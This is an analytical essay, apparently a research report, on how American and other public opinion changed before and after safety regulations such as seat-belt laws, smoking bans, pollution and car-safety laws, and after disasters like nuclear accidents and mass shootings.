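Popular histories often say that 65% of Americans opposed seat-belt laws in 1984. Business Insider's *Before face masks, Americans went to war against seat belts* (2020) attributes the figure to a July 1984 Gallup poll reported in the *Los Angeles Times*. The poll probably continued Gallup's series on a $25 fine for not wearing a seat belt, which 75% had opposed in June 1982. If so, the 65% opposed a law with a penalty, and opposition had already fallen by 10 points in two years. Readers who see only the 1984 figure will probably assume that opposition had never been higher.

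New York had just passed the first general belt law when Gallup took this poll. The car-safety campaigner Ralph Nader described how it passed in *Enforcement Key to Seat Belt Law*, an article from the summer of 1984. After a bill to raise the state's drinking age to 21 failed in May, the embarrassed leaders of both chambers turned to seat belts and, with Governor Mario Cuomo's support, passed a law in a few days. Nader wrote that people had considered such a law politically impossible for nearly two decades. The episode fits Kingdon's idea of a policy window, because the politicians wanted a road-safety measure and one was ready. There is no sign that a rise in public support prompted them to act.

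Opinion in New York, however, may have been less hostile than in the country as a whole. In October 1984, after the law had passed but before it took effect, a state research institute found that 64% of the state's drivers favoured it. Gallup had found 65% opposed nationally three months earlier. The difference is not strong evidence that opinion reversed, because the two polls covered different populations and New Yorkers were judging a law their own state had already passed. The questions may also have differed.

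### The bargain with carmakers

Other states quickly followed New York, partly because of a federal rule issued in July 1984. The rule grew out of a dispute over air bags. In 1977 the Department of Transportation had ordered carmakers to fit new cars with automatic protection, meaning air bags or belts that fasten themselves. The Reagan administration cancelled the order, insurance companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against the administration. Elizabeth Dole, the Secretary of Transportation, then had to find a policy that the court would accept and the industry would tolerate.

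*National Understanding and Acceptance of Occupant Protection Systems* (Loux, Hersey and colleagues, 1986) sets out the terms of her rule. Carmakers had to put automatic protection in 10% of the cars they built in the year from September 1986, then 25% and 40% in the next two years, and in all cars from September 1989. But the department could drop the requirement if, before April 1989, states with two-thirds of the country's population passed belt laws that met federal conditions. Roos describes the threshold as two-thirds of the states, but the rule counted people, so a law in California helped carmakers far more than a law in Wyoming.

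Loux and colleagues used an estimate that an air bag would add about $300 to the price of a car. Every new car already had manual belts, so each large state that passed a belt law brought carmakers closer to avoiding a considerable expense. Carmakers became the main sponsors of these laws. They set up a lobby group, Traffic Safety Now, which had spent $93 million by 1992, according to FEE. That total comes from a summary of tax filings that opponents of belt laws compiled. Executives of General Motors and Chrysler also lobbied state legislators in person.

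In February 1985 a Californian state senator sponsoring a seat belt bill released the results of an industry lobby group's survey of 1,000 residents, in which 51% favoured seat belts and 38% supported air bags. The Los Angeles Times noted in *Governor to Support Bill on Buckling Up* that the pollster had not asked whether people would like a law requiring both.

Carmakers won many state seat-belt laws, but some set fines below $25, and others let police ticket an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for a different offence. These laws did not meet the federal conditions, so the requirement for air bags or other automatic protection remained in force.

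### The federal survey of 1986

By January 1986, 12 of the 48 contiguous states and the District of Columbia had seat belt laws in effect. Loux and colleagues interviewed 1,213 randomly selected adults by telephone that January and February. Where a law was in effect, 80% favoured it and 19% opposed it. Elsewhere, 74% said they would favour a law and 26% said they would oppose one.

When interviewers in places without a belt law in effect added a $25 fine, 61% supported the law and 29% opposed it, compared with 74% and 26% without the fine. Support fell by 13 points, but the fine may account for only about 6 of them. The figures without the fine add up to 100%, which suggests that the researchers left out people with no opinion, while the figures with the fine add up to only 90%. Leaving out the undecided there too would raise support from 61% to about 68%. In 1975, most supporters of a belt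 law had rejected the same fine.

The 74% also omits many people who wrongly believed that their state already had a law, because interviewers asked about a proposed law only if respondents knew of no existing one. About a fifth of respondents in states that had not passed a law made this mistake. Omitting them probably did not change the result much, but their mistake shows how little attention some people had paid to the subject.

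### How fast did opinion change?

The main national polls in date order were as follows.

| Date | Pollster or sponsor | What people were judging | In favour | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | Gallup | Law with a $25 fine | – | 71% |
| February 1975 | Highway Users Federation | State belt law | 41% | 49% |
| 1976 | Yankelovich, for carmakers | Enforced law (drivers only) | 30% | 64% |
| 1977 | Gallup | Law with a $25 fine | – | 78% |
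| 1979 | NHTSA | Law for everyone (drivers only) | 52% | 47% |
| June 1982 | Gallup | Law with a $25 fine | – | 75% |
| July 1984 | Gallup | Belt law, probably with a $25 fine | – | 65% |
| Early 1986 | NHTSA | Belt law, in states without one in effect | 74% | 26% |
| Early 1986 | NHTSA | The same, with a $25 fine | 61% | 29% |
| June 1988 | Gallup | Law with a $25 fine | 54% | 43% |

Support rose from 41% in 1975 to 74% in 1986, an average of 3 percentage points a year.

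Much of the apparent fall in opposition to seat belt laws in the mid-1980s almost certainly comes from comparing different pollsters' questions. Gallup found 65% opposed in July 1984, and the federal survey found 26% opposed in early 1986. These figures suggest that opposition fell by 39 points in 18 months, with nearly all of the change in the two years around the first laws. But in June 1988, Gallup still found 43% opposed to a law with a $25 fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). The 39-point fall could be real only if opposition had collapsed and then recovered.

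Gallup's own polls are a better guide. Opposition was slightly higher in 1982 than in 1973. It then fell by 10 points in the two years to July 1984 and by another 22 points in the four years to June 1988, an average of more than 5 points a year. If opposition fell steadily after July 1984, only about a third of the six-year drop came in the two years around the first law. It could have fallen faster at first, though, as Gallup's figures for 1984 and 1988 don't show how it changed in between.

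The $25 fine in Gallup's question was a smaller penalty in 1988 than in 1973, because inflation had reduced its value to less than $10 in 1973 dollars. Some people who opposed the fine in 1973 might have accepted a smaller one even then, so part of the fall in opposition may reflect inflation.

Differences between the questions weaken the comparison of 1975 with 1986. Gallup found 78% opposed in 1977 and NHTSA found 47% opposed in 1979, although opinion is unlikely to have moved much in between. That 31-point gap is nearly as large as the whole 33-point rise from 1975 to 1986. The 1975 and 1986 questions were probably closer to each other than this, since neither mentioned a fine at first, but the estimate of 3 points a year is still very rough. Support rose at a similar rate in the two federal surveys, both of which offered degrees of support and opposition. It went from 52% of drivers in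 1979 to 74% of adults in states without a law in effect in 1986, a little over 3 points a year.

The direction of change is much more certain than its speed. Every poll series that runs from the 1970s into the second half of the 1980s shows a large gain in support. But support does not seem to have built steadily until a law became possible. For about a decade, opposition to a fine did not fall, even though supporters introduced bills, NHTSA ran information campaigns, and evidence accumulated that belts save lives.

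### Did the laws win people over?

Opposition to seat belt laws fell 32 points in Gallup's polls between 1982 and 1988. About 10 of those points came before any general belt law was in effect, so they can't reflect post-enactment acceptance, the rise in support after people have lived under a rule. Some of the other 22 points could, but they also reflect the views of people in states that still had no law and the effect of several years of campaigning.

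In the 1986 federal survey, support for belt laws was 6 points higher in places where a law was in effect than in places without one. With samples of about 500 in each group, the margin of error for the difference is about 5 points, so the gap was probably real but may have been very small. It does not prove that living under a law increased support, because states where belt laws were already popular may have been the first to pass them.

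New York's surveys come closer to isolating the effect, because they covered the same state before and after the law came into force in December 1984. Loux and colleagues report that 64% of drivers favoured it in October 1984, 65% in March 1985 and 71% in September 1985. The 7-point rise is larger than chance would usually produce with 1,000 drivers in each survey. But there was no comparison state, and support was also rising nationally.

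Behaviour changed much faster than opinion. Observed daytime belt use in New York rose from 16% in October 1984 to 57% the following April, while support for the law barely moved. Support then rose over the summer, while observed belt use fell to 46%. Nader had predicted a public backlash and compliance below 50%. He was nearly right about compliance, but these polls showed no backlash.

People may come to accept belt laws after enactment because those who start wearing a belt stop minding it. The 1986 survey allows a rough check. Among people who almost always wore belts, support was 92% both where a law was in effect and where none was, but these people made up 58% of respondents in places with a law and only 30% elsewhere. If states without a law had had the same share of regular wearers as states with one, and support within each group of belt users had stayed the same, their overall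 support would have been about 82% instead of 74%. The larger share of regular wearers is therefore enough to account for the whole gap in support between the two sets of states. However, people may have worn belts because they liked the law, rather than the reverse.

People who still rarely wore a belt were the exception. Where a belt law was in effect, only 35% of them favoured it, compared with 57% of rare users elsewhere. Loux and colleagues suggest that the law may have hardened their opposition, or that it may have got the less stubborn non-users to wear belts, leaving only the most determined. Either way, a belt law can become more popular overall while its remaining opponents become angrier. In Massachusetts, such opponents soon forced a referendum on repeal.

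Belief in the benefits of seat belts seems to have mattered less than habit. A 1985 study for carmakers, described in the Marist Poll's *Time Machine*, found that 86% of Americans thought seat belts saved lives but only 41% used them. Publicity alone had little effect in Ontario. The province began a $650,000 campaign in June 1974, and a roadside survey of about 6,000 drivers early the next year found that belt use had risen by two points, to 17%. Ontario's seat belt law took effect in January 1976. Belt use reached 75% by February but fell to 48% by June, after the province had exempted shoulder belts in older cars. Officials thought the publicity had at least made the law easier to accept.

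In the United States, the share of drivers wearing seat belts rose from 11% in 1980 to 49% in 1990. In 2025, 91% of adults in front seats wore them. Most people now subject to seat belt laws have never driven without such a law, so we can learn little from their support about how to win over a public that has yet to try a rule.

### Smoking bans and the people they restrict

A ban on smoking in bars and restaurants has an advantage over belt and helmet laws because it protects other people, including the staff. Most adults also do not smoke, so they give up nothing. A majority in favour may therefore be fairly easy to get, and smokers' eventual acceptance of the ban is a more demanding test.

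Ireland banned smoking in almost all indoor workplaces, including pubs, in March 2004. For *Reductions in tobacco smoke pollution and increases in support for smoke-free public places* (2006), Fong, Hyland and colleagues surveyed Irish smokers in the winter before the ban and again a year later. The share who supported a total ban rose from 13% to 46% for pubs, from 45% to 77% for restaurants, and from 43% to 67% for workplaces. The researchers also surveyed smokers in the United Kingdom, which had no such law at the time, and found much smaller changes. Because of this comparison, the Irish study is stronger evidence that people come to accept a law after it is enacted than anything in the American seat-belt record.

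The Irish government had announced its plan in January 2003, so smokers had heard the ban debated for most of a year before the first interviews, but few supported a ban in pubs by then. After eight or nine months under the ban, support had risen by 33 points, as much as American support for belt laws rose between 1975 and 1986. More than half of Irish smokers still did not support a total ban in pubs, yet 83% said the law was a good or very good thing. Some apparently approved of the law overall but wished it exempted pubs.

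Support for New York's 2003 ban on smoking in bars and restaurants was already 64% before it took effect, and later rose to 80%. The increase may have come from people accepting the ban after it was enacted, but without a comparison like the British one, it could also reflect a wider change in attitudes to smoking.

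## Poll records: car standards, pollution and drug safety

A law that makes companies fit better brakes or cleaner exhausts costs most people nothing, except perhaps through higher prices. Such rules might therefore have majority support early. If so, the main change before enactment would be in how important people consider the issue, and the percentage in favour would hardly move. There is enough American polling on pollution to test this reasonably well, but much less on car design. The evidence on the 1962 drug law is mostly about what politicians and newspapers did.

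### Pollution from 1965 to 1970

*The Nation Tackles Air and Water Pollution* (Layzer and Rinfret, 2019) says that pollsters did not think pollution worth asking about before 1965. From that year, the Opinion Research Corporation, a commercial polling firm, regularly surveyed about 2,000 Americans on how serious air and water pollution were in their area. The table gives the percentages who answered "very serious" or "somewhat serious". The firm has no figures for 1969.

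| Year | Air pollution | Water pollution |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 28% | 35% |
| 1966 | 48% | 49% |
| 1967 | 53% | 52% |
| 1968 | 55% | 58% |
| 1970 | 69% | 74% |

People were asked to compare their area with other parts of the country. Most must have ignored this, since three-quarters of Americans are very unlikely to have had unusually dirty water.

Hazel Erskine, who collected the pollution polls for *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 1972, wrote that public alarm about pollution "sprang from nowhere" and became widespread within a few years. Concern about air pollution did rise quickly, by 41 points in five years. But 20 of those points came between 1965 and 1966, so the alarm began earlier than most accounts of Earth Day suggest.

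Few people named pollution as a major national problem until much later. When the same firm asked people in May 1969 to name the most important problems facing the country, apart from Vietnam and foreign affairs, 1% mentioned pollution. The figure was this low even after a highly publicised disaster that January, when an oil well off Santa Barbara, California, blew out, leaked for weeks and fouled 20 miles of beaches. The Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations' *Protecting the Environment* (1981) quotes two specialists who in 1969 saw signs that interest was already past its peak. Neither presidential candidate had said much about the subject in the 1968 campaign.

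By May 1971, 25% named pollution, more than named anything except inflation and the cost of living. Gallup found a similar rise when it showed people a list of ten national problems and asked which three the government should concentrate on. In 1965, 17% chose reducing pollution, which ranked ninth. In late April 1970, 53% chose it, and it ranked second, behind crime. These figures are higher partly because a list reminds people of problems they would not have thought of themselves.

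Gallup took its second poll just after the first Earth Day, 22 April 1970, when an estimated 20 million people joined demonstrations, clean-ups and classes across the country. Neither series has a reading between May 1969 and Earth Day, so the polls cannot show whether Earth Day caused the rise. The Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations called the question of which came first a "chicken and egg" dilemma. President Nixon had already called for broad new pollution rules in his State of the Union address that January, and the *CBS Evening News* began a regular feature on the environment in April. In Zaller's terms, people who followed the news were hearing the same message from leaders of both parties.

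None of these questions asked about a rule. The best evidence of support for one comes from a national survey commissioned in 1967 by the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association. In that survey, 75% favoured having carmakers fit a pollution-control device even if it made cars more expensive. The result alarmed the institute, according to Climate Files' *1967 API Public Opinion Survey on Air and Water Pollution*. The oil industry had no obvious reason to exaggerate the demand for regulation, though it may have preferred a question about carmakers to one about fuel. Congress had told officials in 1965 to set exhaust standards for new cars, so respondents were not judging an entirely new idea.

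Even so, a large majority accepted this rule and its cost two years before the poll in which 1% of Americans named pollution as a leading problem. That fits the claim about company rules fairly well. But many more people also came to think pollution was serious, so salience was not the only thing that changed. Without a 1970 poll asking the same question about the device, it is impossible to tell whether support for it rose as well.

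### What salience added

Congress passed clean air laws in 1963, 1965 and 1967, before the public took a strong interest in the issue. But the 1967 law had no deadlines or penalties, and by 1970 no state had a complete set of standards for any pollutant. In 1969 Congress also passed the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies consider the environmental effects of their plans. It became one of the most important American environmental laws, yet it attracted little public interest or lobbying while Congress was drafting it. A rule can evidently pass without much public interest if no powerful group sees a reason to stop it.

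Greater public attention to pollution seems to have made the next law stricter. Nixon sent Congress an air pollution bill in February 1970, partly to get ahead of Senator Edmund Muskie, his likely opponent in the 1972 election. The House passed a slightly stronger version by 374 votes to 1. Muskie, who had long regarded pollution as a matter for the states, proposed only modest changes in March. In May a study group led by Ralph Nader accused him of neglecting the issue until Nixon took it up, and the press covered the accusation widely.

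Muskie's subcommittee then produced a much tougher bill. It required a 90% cut in the main pollutants from new cars by 1975, and national air quality standards based on health alone, regardless of cost. The Senate passed it 73–0 in September, and Nixon signed a similar final version on 31 December. *Air pollution and contemporary environmental politics* (1973) called the results of lawmaking under these new conditions "policy beyond capability". Layzer and Rinfret add that business was too poorly organised at the time to lobby effectively.

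Most people then stopped thinking of pollution as a leading problem, as Downs would have predicted, but they still worried about it when asked. In Harris polls that Resources for the Future reviewed, the share who called air pollution "very serious" rose from 34% in 1973 to 66% in 1976. There was only a faint sign of the backlash that the thermostatic model of opinion might predict. The share of Americans who thought the government was spending too much on the environment rose from 7% in 1973 to 11% in 1977, when 47% still thought it was spending too little.

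*Environmental problems and protection* (Dunlap and Scarce, 1991) reviewed a wide range of national trends and found that support had persisted since then and had recently risen substantially. Salience did not rise with it. In January 1996, 12% of Americans named air and water pollution among the things that concerned them most, according to Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion on the Environment*. A forecast based only on salience would have badly underestimated how many people were willing to defend the laws.

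### Nader, General Motors and the 1966 car-safety law

Americans told pollsters that they wanted safer cars decades before Congress acted. In March 1939, Gallup asked about ten road-safety proposals. Compulsory inspection of brakes and headlights was favoured by 90%, and 74% approved of "speed governors" that would stop cars from exceeding 50 miles per hour. Car owners were nearly as favourable as everyone else. The proposals mentioned no prices, which must have helped, but respondents did not agree to everything, as 54% rejected special markings for the cars of drivers who had caused accidents.

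The federal government set no general safety standards for cars for the next 27 years. It regulated the safety of trains, ships and aircraft but left cars to the states. Manufacturers argued that drivers and roads caused accidents. In Gallup's 1965 list of ten national problems, "improving highway safety" came eighth, just above pollution, although road accidents killed 49,000 Americans that year.

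Senator Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut opened hearings on the federal government's role in traffic safety on 22 March 1965. The Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings* (2022) recounts that he recruited Nader, a lawyer who was writing a book about dangerous car design, as an unpaid consultant. The book, *Unsafe at Any Speed*, came out in November and at first attracted little notice. The Federal Highway Administration's history of the hearings quotes Nader's testimony of 10 February 1966, in which he argued that society should protect "even the nut behind the wheel" from the results of a moment's carelessness.

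Carmakers were already making concessions. That same month, General Motors announced that all its 1967 models would have dual brakes and a steering column that collapsed in a crash. Time's *Why Cars Must and Can Be Made Safer*, an essay from that spring, described the company as racing to stay ahead of federal regulators.

In March it came out that General Motors had hired private detectives to follow Nader. The company's chief executive, James Roche, admitted this to Ribicoff's subcommittee and apologised. According to a biography quoted by Daugherty, Nader was on all the network news programmes that evening and on front pages across the country the next morning. Nader's book became a bestseller. In *NHTSA's Past and Potential*, Nader (2006) recalled that he had already worked with reporters for months on the carmakers' suppression of safety improvements.

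President Johnson's original bill would have required no new safety features before the 1970 models. Senators had been complaining about this delay, and Congress passed a much stricter law. It ordered the government to set standards, banned the sale of cars that did not meet them, and made manufacturers tell owners about safety defects. The Senate vote was 76–0 and the House vote 365–0. Johnson signed the law on 9 September 1966, less than six months after Roche's apology.

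Pollsters seem to have asked very little about federal car standards in 1965 and 1966, so it is hard to tell how far public opinion changed between 1965 and the following summer. A 1966 Gallup poll cited by the Marist Poll asked about belt use instead, and found that 32% of people with seat belts in their cars always wore them. There are conflicting accounts of public opinion at the time. A University of Delaware guide to its congressional papers refers to popular calls for action after Nader's book and a report on the 1965 death toll. Time magazine wrote that the public was "becoming aroused", but that most people were apathetic about seat belts.

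The industry relied on evidence from sales and showrooms instead. Lee Iacocca of Ford said that styling sold cars and safety did not, and carmakers often pointed to a heavily advertised "safety car" of 1956 that had flopped. An editorial in the trade magazine Automotive Fleet claimed that surveys in dealers' showrooms had found "a distinct apathy" towards the proposed features. However, sales are a weak guide to support for a law, because a buyer who will not pay extra for a padded dashboard may still want every manufacturer to be required to fit one.

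The car law is therefore consistent with the claim but does little to confirm it. The bestseller and the news coverage suggest that public attention to car safety rose quickly in the spring of 1966. A majority may have supported federal standards all along, as the 1939 poll weakly suggests, or that majority may have formed in a few weeks. The unanimous votes are compatible with both possibilities.

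Air bags are a counterexample. In 1984 a Cambridge Reports survey found that 37% of Americans supported requiring passive restraints such as air bags, while 42% favoured laws making people wear belts. Air bags also had less support than belts in an industry survey in California soon afterwards. The national survey understates support for both measures if respondents had to choose one, but neither survey shows an early majority for air bags, which were expensive and which few drivers had ever seen. Support for regulating car design in general was much higher a decade later. In a late 1995 survey for the U.S. Department of Transportation, more than two-thirds of respondents thought the government should set standards for crash safety and safety equipment.

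### Thalidomide and the drug law of 1962

The 1962 drug law began as an attack on high prices. Estes Kefauver, a Democratic senator from Tennessee, started hearings on the drug industry in December 1959 as chairman of the Senate's antitrust subcommittee. His 1961 bill would have made companies license their patented drugs to competitors after three years, in return for a royalty. It also required them to prove that a drug worked before they sold it. Drug companies fought the bill, the Kennedy administration gave Kefauver little help, and in June 1962 the Senate Judiciary Committee approved a much weaker version without the licensing requirement.

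On 15 July, the *Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration, had kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market. Thousands of babies in other countries, especially West Germany, had been born with missing or shortened limbs after their mothers took it during pregnancy. President Kennedy then backed a stronger bill. Both chambers passed it unanimously, and he signed it on 10 October, less than three months after the article.

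Companies now needed well-controlled studies to show that a new drug was effective. They also had to wait for the agency's approval, whereas under the previous law a drug could go on sale if officials did not object in time. But the law did not restore compulsory licensing, and Kefauver's attempt to lower prices through the patent system failed.

The new law did not fit the scandal very well. Kelsey had stopped thalidomide with powers Congress had granted in 1938, when it first required companies to show that new drugs were safe. Requiring proof of effectiveness addressed a different problem, but Kefauver's staff had a bill ready, and politicians wanted to be seen acting on drugs. Kingdon would call this an open policy window. The price provisions had no obvious connection with injured babies and would have cost the companies a great deal, so it is not surprising that they failed while the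 testing rules passed.

This evidence does not show how many Americans favoured stricter drug rules before July 1962. The speed of events suggests that attention changed more than opinion, but a story this horrifying could also have changed many minds within a week.

Public opinion in 1906 is even harder to judge, because national polls like Gallup's began about three decades later. That year Congress passed the Meat Inspection Act and the Pure Food and Drug Act, after journalists had exposed adulterated products and Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* had described filthy conditions in Chicago's meatpacking plants. Historians infer public outrage from the press and from letters, which are no more reliable here than in the interlock affair. The meatpackers' behaviour may be better evidence, because they had money at stake. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a law review article,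 recounts that the largest firms at first opposed federal inspection but accepted it as customers lost trust in their meat, on condition that taxpayers would pay for the inspectors.

### Who pays, who notices and who organises

Companies usually pass the cost of a rule on to customers, but most customers never see it as a separate item. Carmakers made about half a dozen safety features standard on their 1966 models and added an average of $60 to the price. Few buyers could have said how much of a new car's price was due to safety. People also seem to prefer paying this way. A 1973 review of opinion polls, *Public opinion and pollution*, found Americans willing to pay a considerable amount for a cleaner environment through higher prices for polluting products, but not through higher personal taxes.

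A questionnaire on the Clean Air Act of 1990, published by the Lincoln Institute, shows the difference clearly. Of those who answered, 92% thought it reasonable to make businesses install better pollution controls. Only 33% thought it reasonable to ration the use of barbecues, lawnmowers and fireplaces, 23% to require electric cars, and none to raise property taxes. The percentages would fit a group of about 13 people, so they illustrate the pattern but don't show how common it is.

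The ignition interlock of 1973 was also legally a rule on carmakers, but drivers encountered it every time they tried to start the car, and they reacted as if Congress had regulated them personally. The speed governors in Gallup's 1939 poll might have provoked the same reaction once drivers had to live with them, despite their 74% support. Whether ordinary people will feel a law in daily life probably predicts public support better than whom the law names. When a rule's costs are hidden, people have little reason to resent it, but they also have little reason to demand it until a scandal or a campaign draws their attention.

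Opponents also organise differently. Motorcyclists had to build a movement to get helmet laws repealed, whereas a large company already has lawyers, lobbyists and contacts in the legislature, and may not even need to use them. In Gary, Indiana, a city that U.S. Steel had founded and still dominated, officials passed no air pollution ordinance until 1962. The company never openly fought one, but the Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations describes a widespread fear that it would move production elsewhere if the city acted. Company executives would agree with activists that the smoke was terrible, and then do nothing. One activist complained that something might have come of it "if only there had been a fight".

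Companies can bargain over a rule in ways that scattered individuals cannot. By 1965 carmakers preferred one federal exhaust standard to 50 state standards, so they opposed that year's law less strongly. The meatpackers got inspection at public expense. So when a rule regulating companies passes, its terms may differ considerably from what the public thought it was supporting.

Fiorina (1973) argued in *Public Opinion and Pollution* that public opinion, though "latent, uncrystallized, uncertain", limits what is politically feasible. Those limits can hold after public attention has faded. Nixon vetoed the Clean Water Act in October 1972, largely because of its cost, and both chambers overrode him by the next afternoon. Business and conservative groups then organised against the clean air and clean water laws and have tried for decades to weaken them. Layzer and Rinfret judge that these efforts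 have had little success, because environmental groups have repeatedly alerted the public when the laws came under attack.

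## What accidents and attacks do to public support

American polls from the 1960s are too sparse to show how thalidomide or the Santa Barbara oil spill affected support for regulation. Later disasters are better covered by polls, and a few happened while a large survey was under way. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, widely noticed harm that draws attention to a problem. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia article, says the effects of such events vary over time and across policy areas. Studies of public opinion bear this out. Some find a clear rise in support for regulation after a disaster, others find no change, and two teams using the same survey reached opposite conclusions.

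### How to tell whether an event changed minds

The simplest way to measure the effect of the coach crash is to compare a poll on the speed device from before the crash with one from after it. But pollsters tend to ask about a subject once it is in the news, so the earlier poll is often old or missing. If it is a year old, support may already have been rising before the crash, or something else that happened between the polls may have changed it.

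A survey that was already under way on the day of the crash allows a better comparison, because some people will have answered shortly before it and others shortly after, and little else will have changed in those few days. But people who answer a survey at once may differ from people who need several reminders, and more of those who need reminders will have answered after the crash. The comparison also shows only the immediate reaction.

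Researchers can instead compare people who live near the crash with people who live far away, which does not require an earlier poll. However, coaches may crash more often in areas where people already have unusual views on speeding. News coverage can also change the views of people who live far away. If the crash raised support by 12 points in the town where it happened and by 10 points everywhere else, this method would find an effect of only 2 points.

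In a panel study, researchers question the same people before and after the event. They can see who changed their mind, and a person's fixed traits, such as upbringing, can't account for the change. But some people drop out between interviews, and those who stay may be more interested in politics. Researchers must also decide who counts as exposed to the event, and this decision has caused most of the problems in research on mass shootings.

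### Three nuclear accidents

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, releasing some radioactive gas but too little to cause measurable harm. The Harris polling firm had been asking Americans since 1975 whether they favoured building more nuclear power plants. Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* gives the poll results from around the time of the accident.

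| Date of poll | Supporters' lead over opponents |
|---|---|
| Before the accident | 26 points |
| Shortly after | 1 point |
| August 1979 | 19 points |
| October–November 1979 | Opponents ahead in two polls |
| January 1980 | 12 points |

Each person who switches sides changes the lead by two points, so the initial fall of 25 points would require about one adult in eight to turn against new plants. Nine months later, roughly half of the effect remained, a net rise of 7 points in opposition. Supporters had lost their lead again in the autumn, when the Kemeny Commission, the official inquiry, released its report. An inquiry can apparently revive the reaction to an accident after the headlines have stopped.

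Answers to other questions hardly changed. The share of Americans who thought nuclear plants were "not so safe" rose by only 2 points, to 30%. In October 1978, 56% had opposed having a plant in their own community, and a poll soon after the accident found almost the same share. Resources for the Future suggests that the reaction was mild partly because opinion had already begun to turn before the accident. The accident was also ambiguous, since people could credit either the emergency systems or luck for the outcome. And Americans that year ranked energy shortages second only to inflation among the country's problems.

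Some pollsters asked people whether the accident had changed their minds. HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, a review of archived polls, reports that 42% said Three Mile Island had made them less inclined to support nuclear power, and as many said it had made no difference. The 42% figure is far larger than the 7-point rise in opposition, presumably because it includes many people who had already opposed nuclear power or who still supported it, but less strongly. Pollsters ask this kind of question after most disasters, and the answers almost always exaggerate the effect.

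Opposing new plants is also different from supporting a safety rule. Between 67% and 75% of Americans approved of a temporary halt to new plants until safety questions were answered, but only 21% to 26% objected to licensing more plants if the government insisted on better safety standards. Pollsters could change opposition by 40 points by varying how much reassurance a question gave, more than the accident changed it on any question.

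The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986 killed about 30 people within three months and spread contamination across Europe. Afterwards, 62% of Americans opposed building more nuclear plants in the United States. According to HuffPost, this was the first majority against new plants, and the shift was long-lasting. The figure does not show how much of the opposition Chernobyl caused, because opinion had been turning against nuclear power since before Three Mile Island and the review includes no poll from early 1986 with the same question. In one poll, fewer than half of opponents (45%) wanted to close existing plants, or about 28% of all adults if opponents made up 62% of the public. After Three Mile Island, 23% of Americans had wanted every plant closed.

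Americans reacted even less to the meltdowns at Fukushima, Japan, in March 2011. In a Quinnipiac poll, 57% said the accident had no effect on their support for new plants. By that September, support for using nuclear energy had dropped, but supporters still outnumbered opponents by nearly two to one. The larger decline came between 2015 and 2016, when support in Gallup's polls fell from 51% to 44% and opposition rose from 43% to 54% (Common Dreams, 2016). This was the first majority opposed to nuclear energy since Gallup began asking in 1994. Fukushima is unlikely to have caused a decline five years later, so comparing 2010 with 2016 would probably overstate its effect. Cheaper oil and gas are a more plausible cause. The decline did not last. *Record High Public Support for Nuclear Energy* (Bisconti, 2022) reports that by May 2022 support had reached a record high in a survey series that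 began in 1983.

Other countries reacted much more strongly. *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), AI Impacts' list of disasters and the policies that followed them, reports that European opinion turned sharply against nuclear power after Chernobyl, and that a referendum led Italy to close all its plants. After Fukushima, Japan shut down all its reactors and later restarted some, while Germany decided to close its reactors for good. AI Impacts says it checked some entries less thoroughly than others, and government decisions are only indirect evidence of public opinion. Still, distance from the accident can't explain why Germany gave up nuclear power when Japan did not. Germany had a large anti-nuclear movement long before 2011, and Fukushima gave it an opportunity to push for closure.

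### Mass shootings in the United States

Mass shootings are so frequent in the United States that researchers can study many at once. National polls often change little after them. WRVO's *Will Newtown Killings Shift Public's Attitude On Guns?* (2012) reports that Pew Research Center's polls on gun control barely moved after a gunman killed six people in Tucson, Arizona, in January 2011, or after the shooting at a Colorado cinema the next year. Support for gun control did jump after the Columbine school shooting of 1999, and again after December 2012, when a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut. Both times it soon returned to its long decline, from clear majorities in the 1990s to less than half of Americans by the late 2000s.

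Newman and Hartman (2019), in *Mass Shootings and Public Support for Gun Control*, tested whether shootings raise support for gun control more among people who live near them. They used a 2010 survey of about 55,000 Americans and measured how far each person lived from the nearest mass public shooting since 1966. They adjusted for party, income, local murder rates, the number of gun shops and many other factors. They estimated that 39% of people in a ZIP code where a shooting had occurred wanted stricter laws on gun sales, compared with 32% of those who lived farthest away.

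The 7-point gap is small for the distance it covers, since the people farthest away lived in Alaska, 870 miles from any of the shootings. Newman and Hartman found no sign that the effect was concentrated at short range. If it is spread evenly, living 100 miles closer adds less than 1 point. The estimate is also only about 1.9 times its standard error, which is borderline by the usual standard for ruling out chance.

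People near a mass shooting were more supportive of gun control, but their views on abortion, climate change, gay marriage and immigration were not more liberal. This suggests that the result is not explained by mass shootings being slightly more common in liberal areas with few gun shops, where support for gun control is high anyway. Shootings had no detectable effect if they were more than 20 years old or if fewer than five people were killed or injured, while those with more victims had a larger effect. Democrats, independents and Republicans did not differ significantly in how they responded.

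Newman and Hartman also tested this on a panel of 9,500 people from the same survey, who answered the question again in late 2012, before Sandy Hook. People who had experienced a nearby shooting since the first interview became 6 points more likely to want stricter laws, compared with everyone else.

David Barney and Brian Schaffner reanalysed the panel in *Reexamining the Effect of Mass Shootings on Public Support for Gun Control* (2019) and found an average effect close to zero. Democrats near a shooting had become more supportive of gun control, and Republicans less supportive. *Why Mass Shootings Don’t Lead to Gun Control* (2019), an article in Tufts Now, published by Schaffner's university, presents this as what happens to American opinion after each mass shooting. The panel analysis compares people who lived near a shooting with people who did not, so its finding is narrower.

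The two teams disagreed mainly about whom to count as exposed. Newman and Hartman counted people as exposed only if the shooting closest to their home in the whole database happened between the interviews. Someone who lived 10 miles from a shooting in 2005 and 30 miles from another in 2011 therefore counted as unexposed. Barney and Schaffner counted everyone who lived near a shooting that happened between the interviews, regardless of earlier shootings. Their exposed group had 2,592 people, compared with 621 in Newman and Hartman's.

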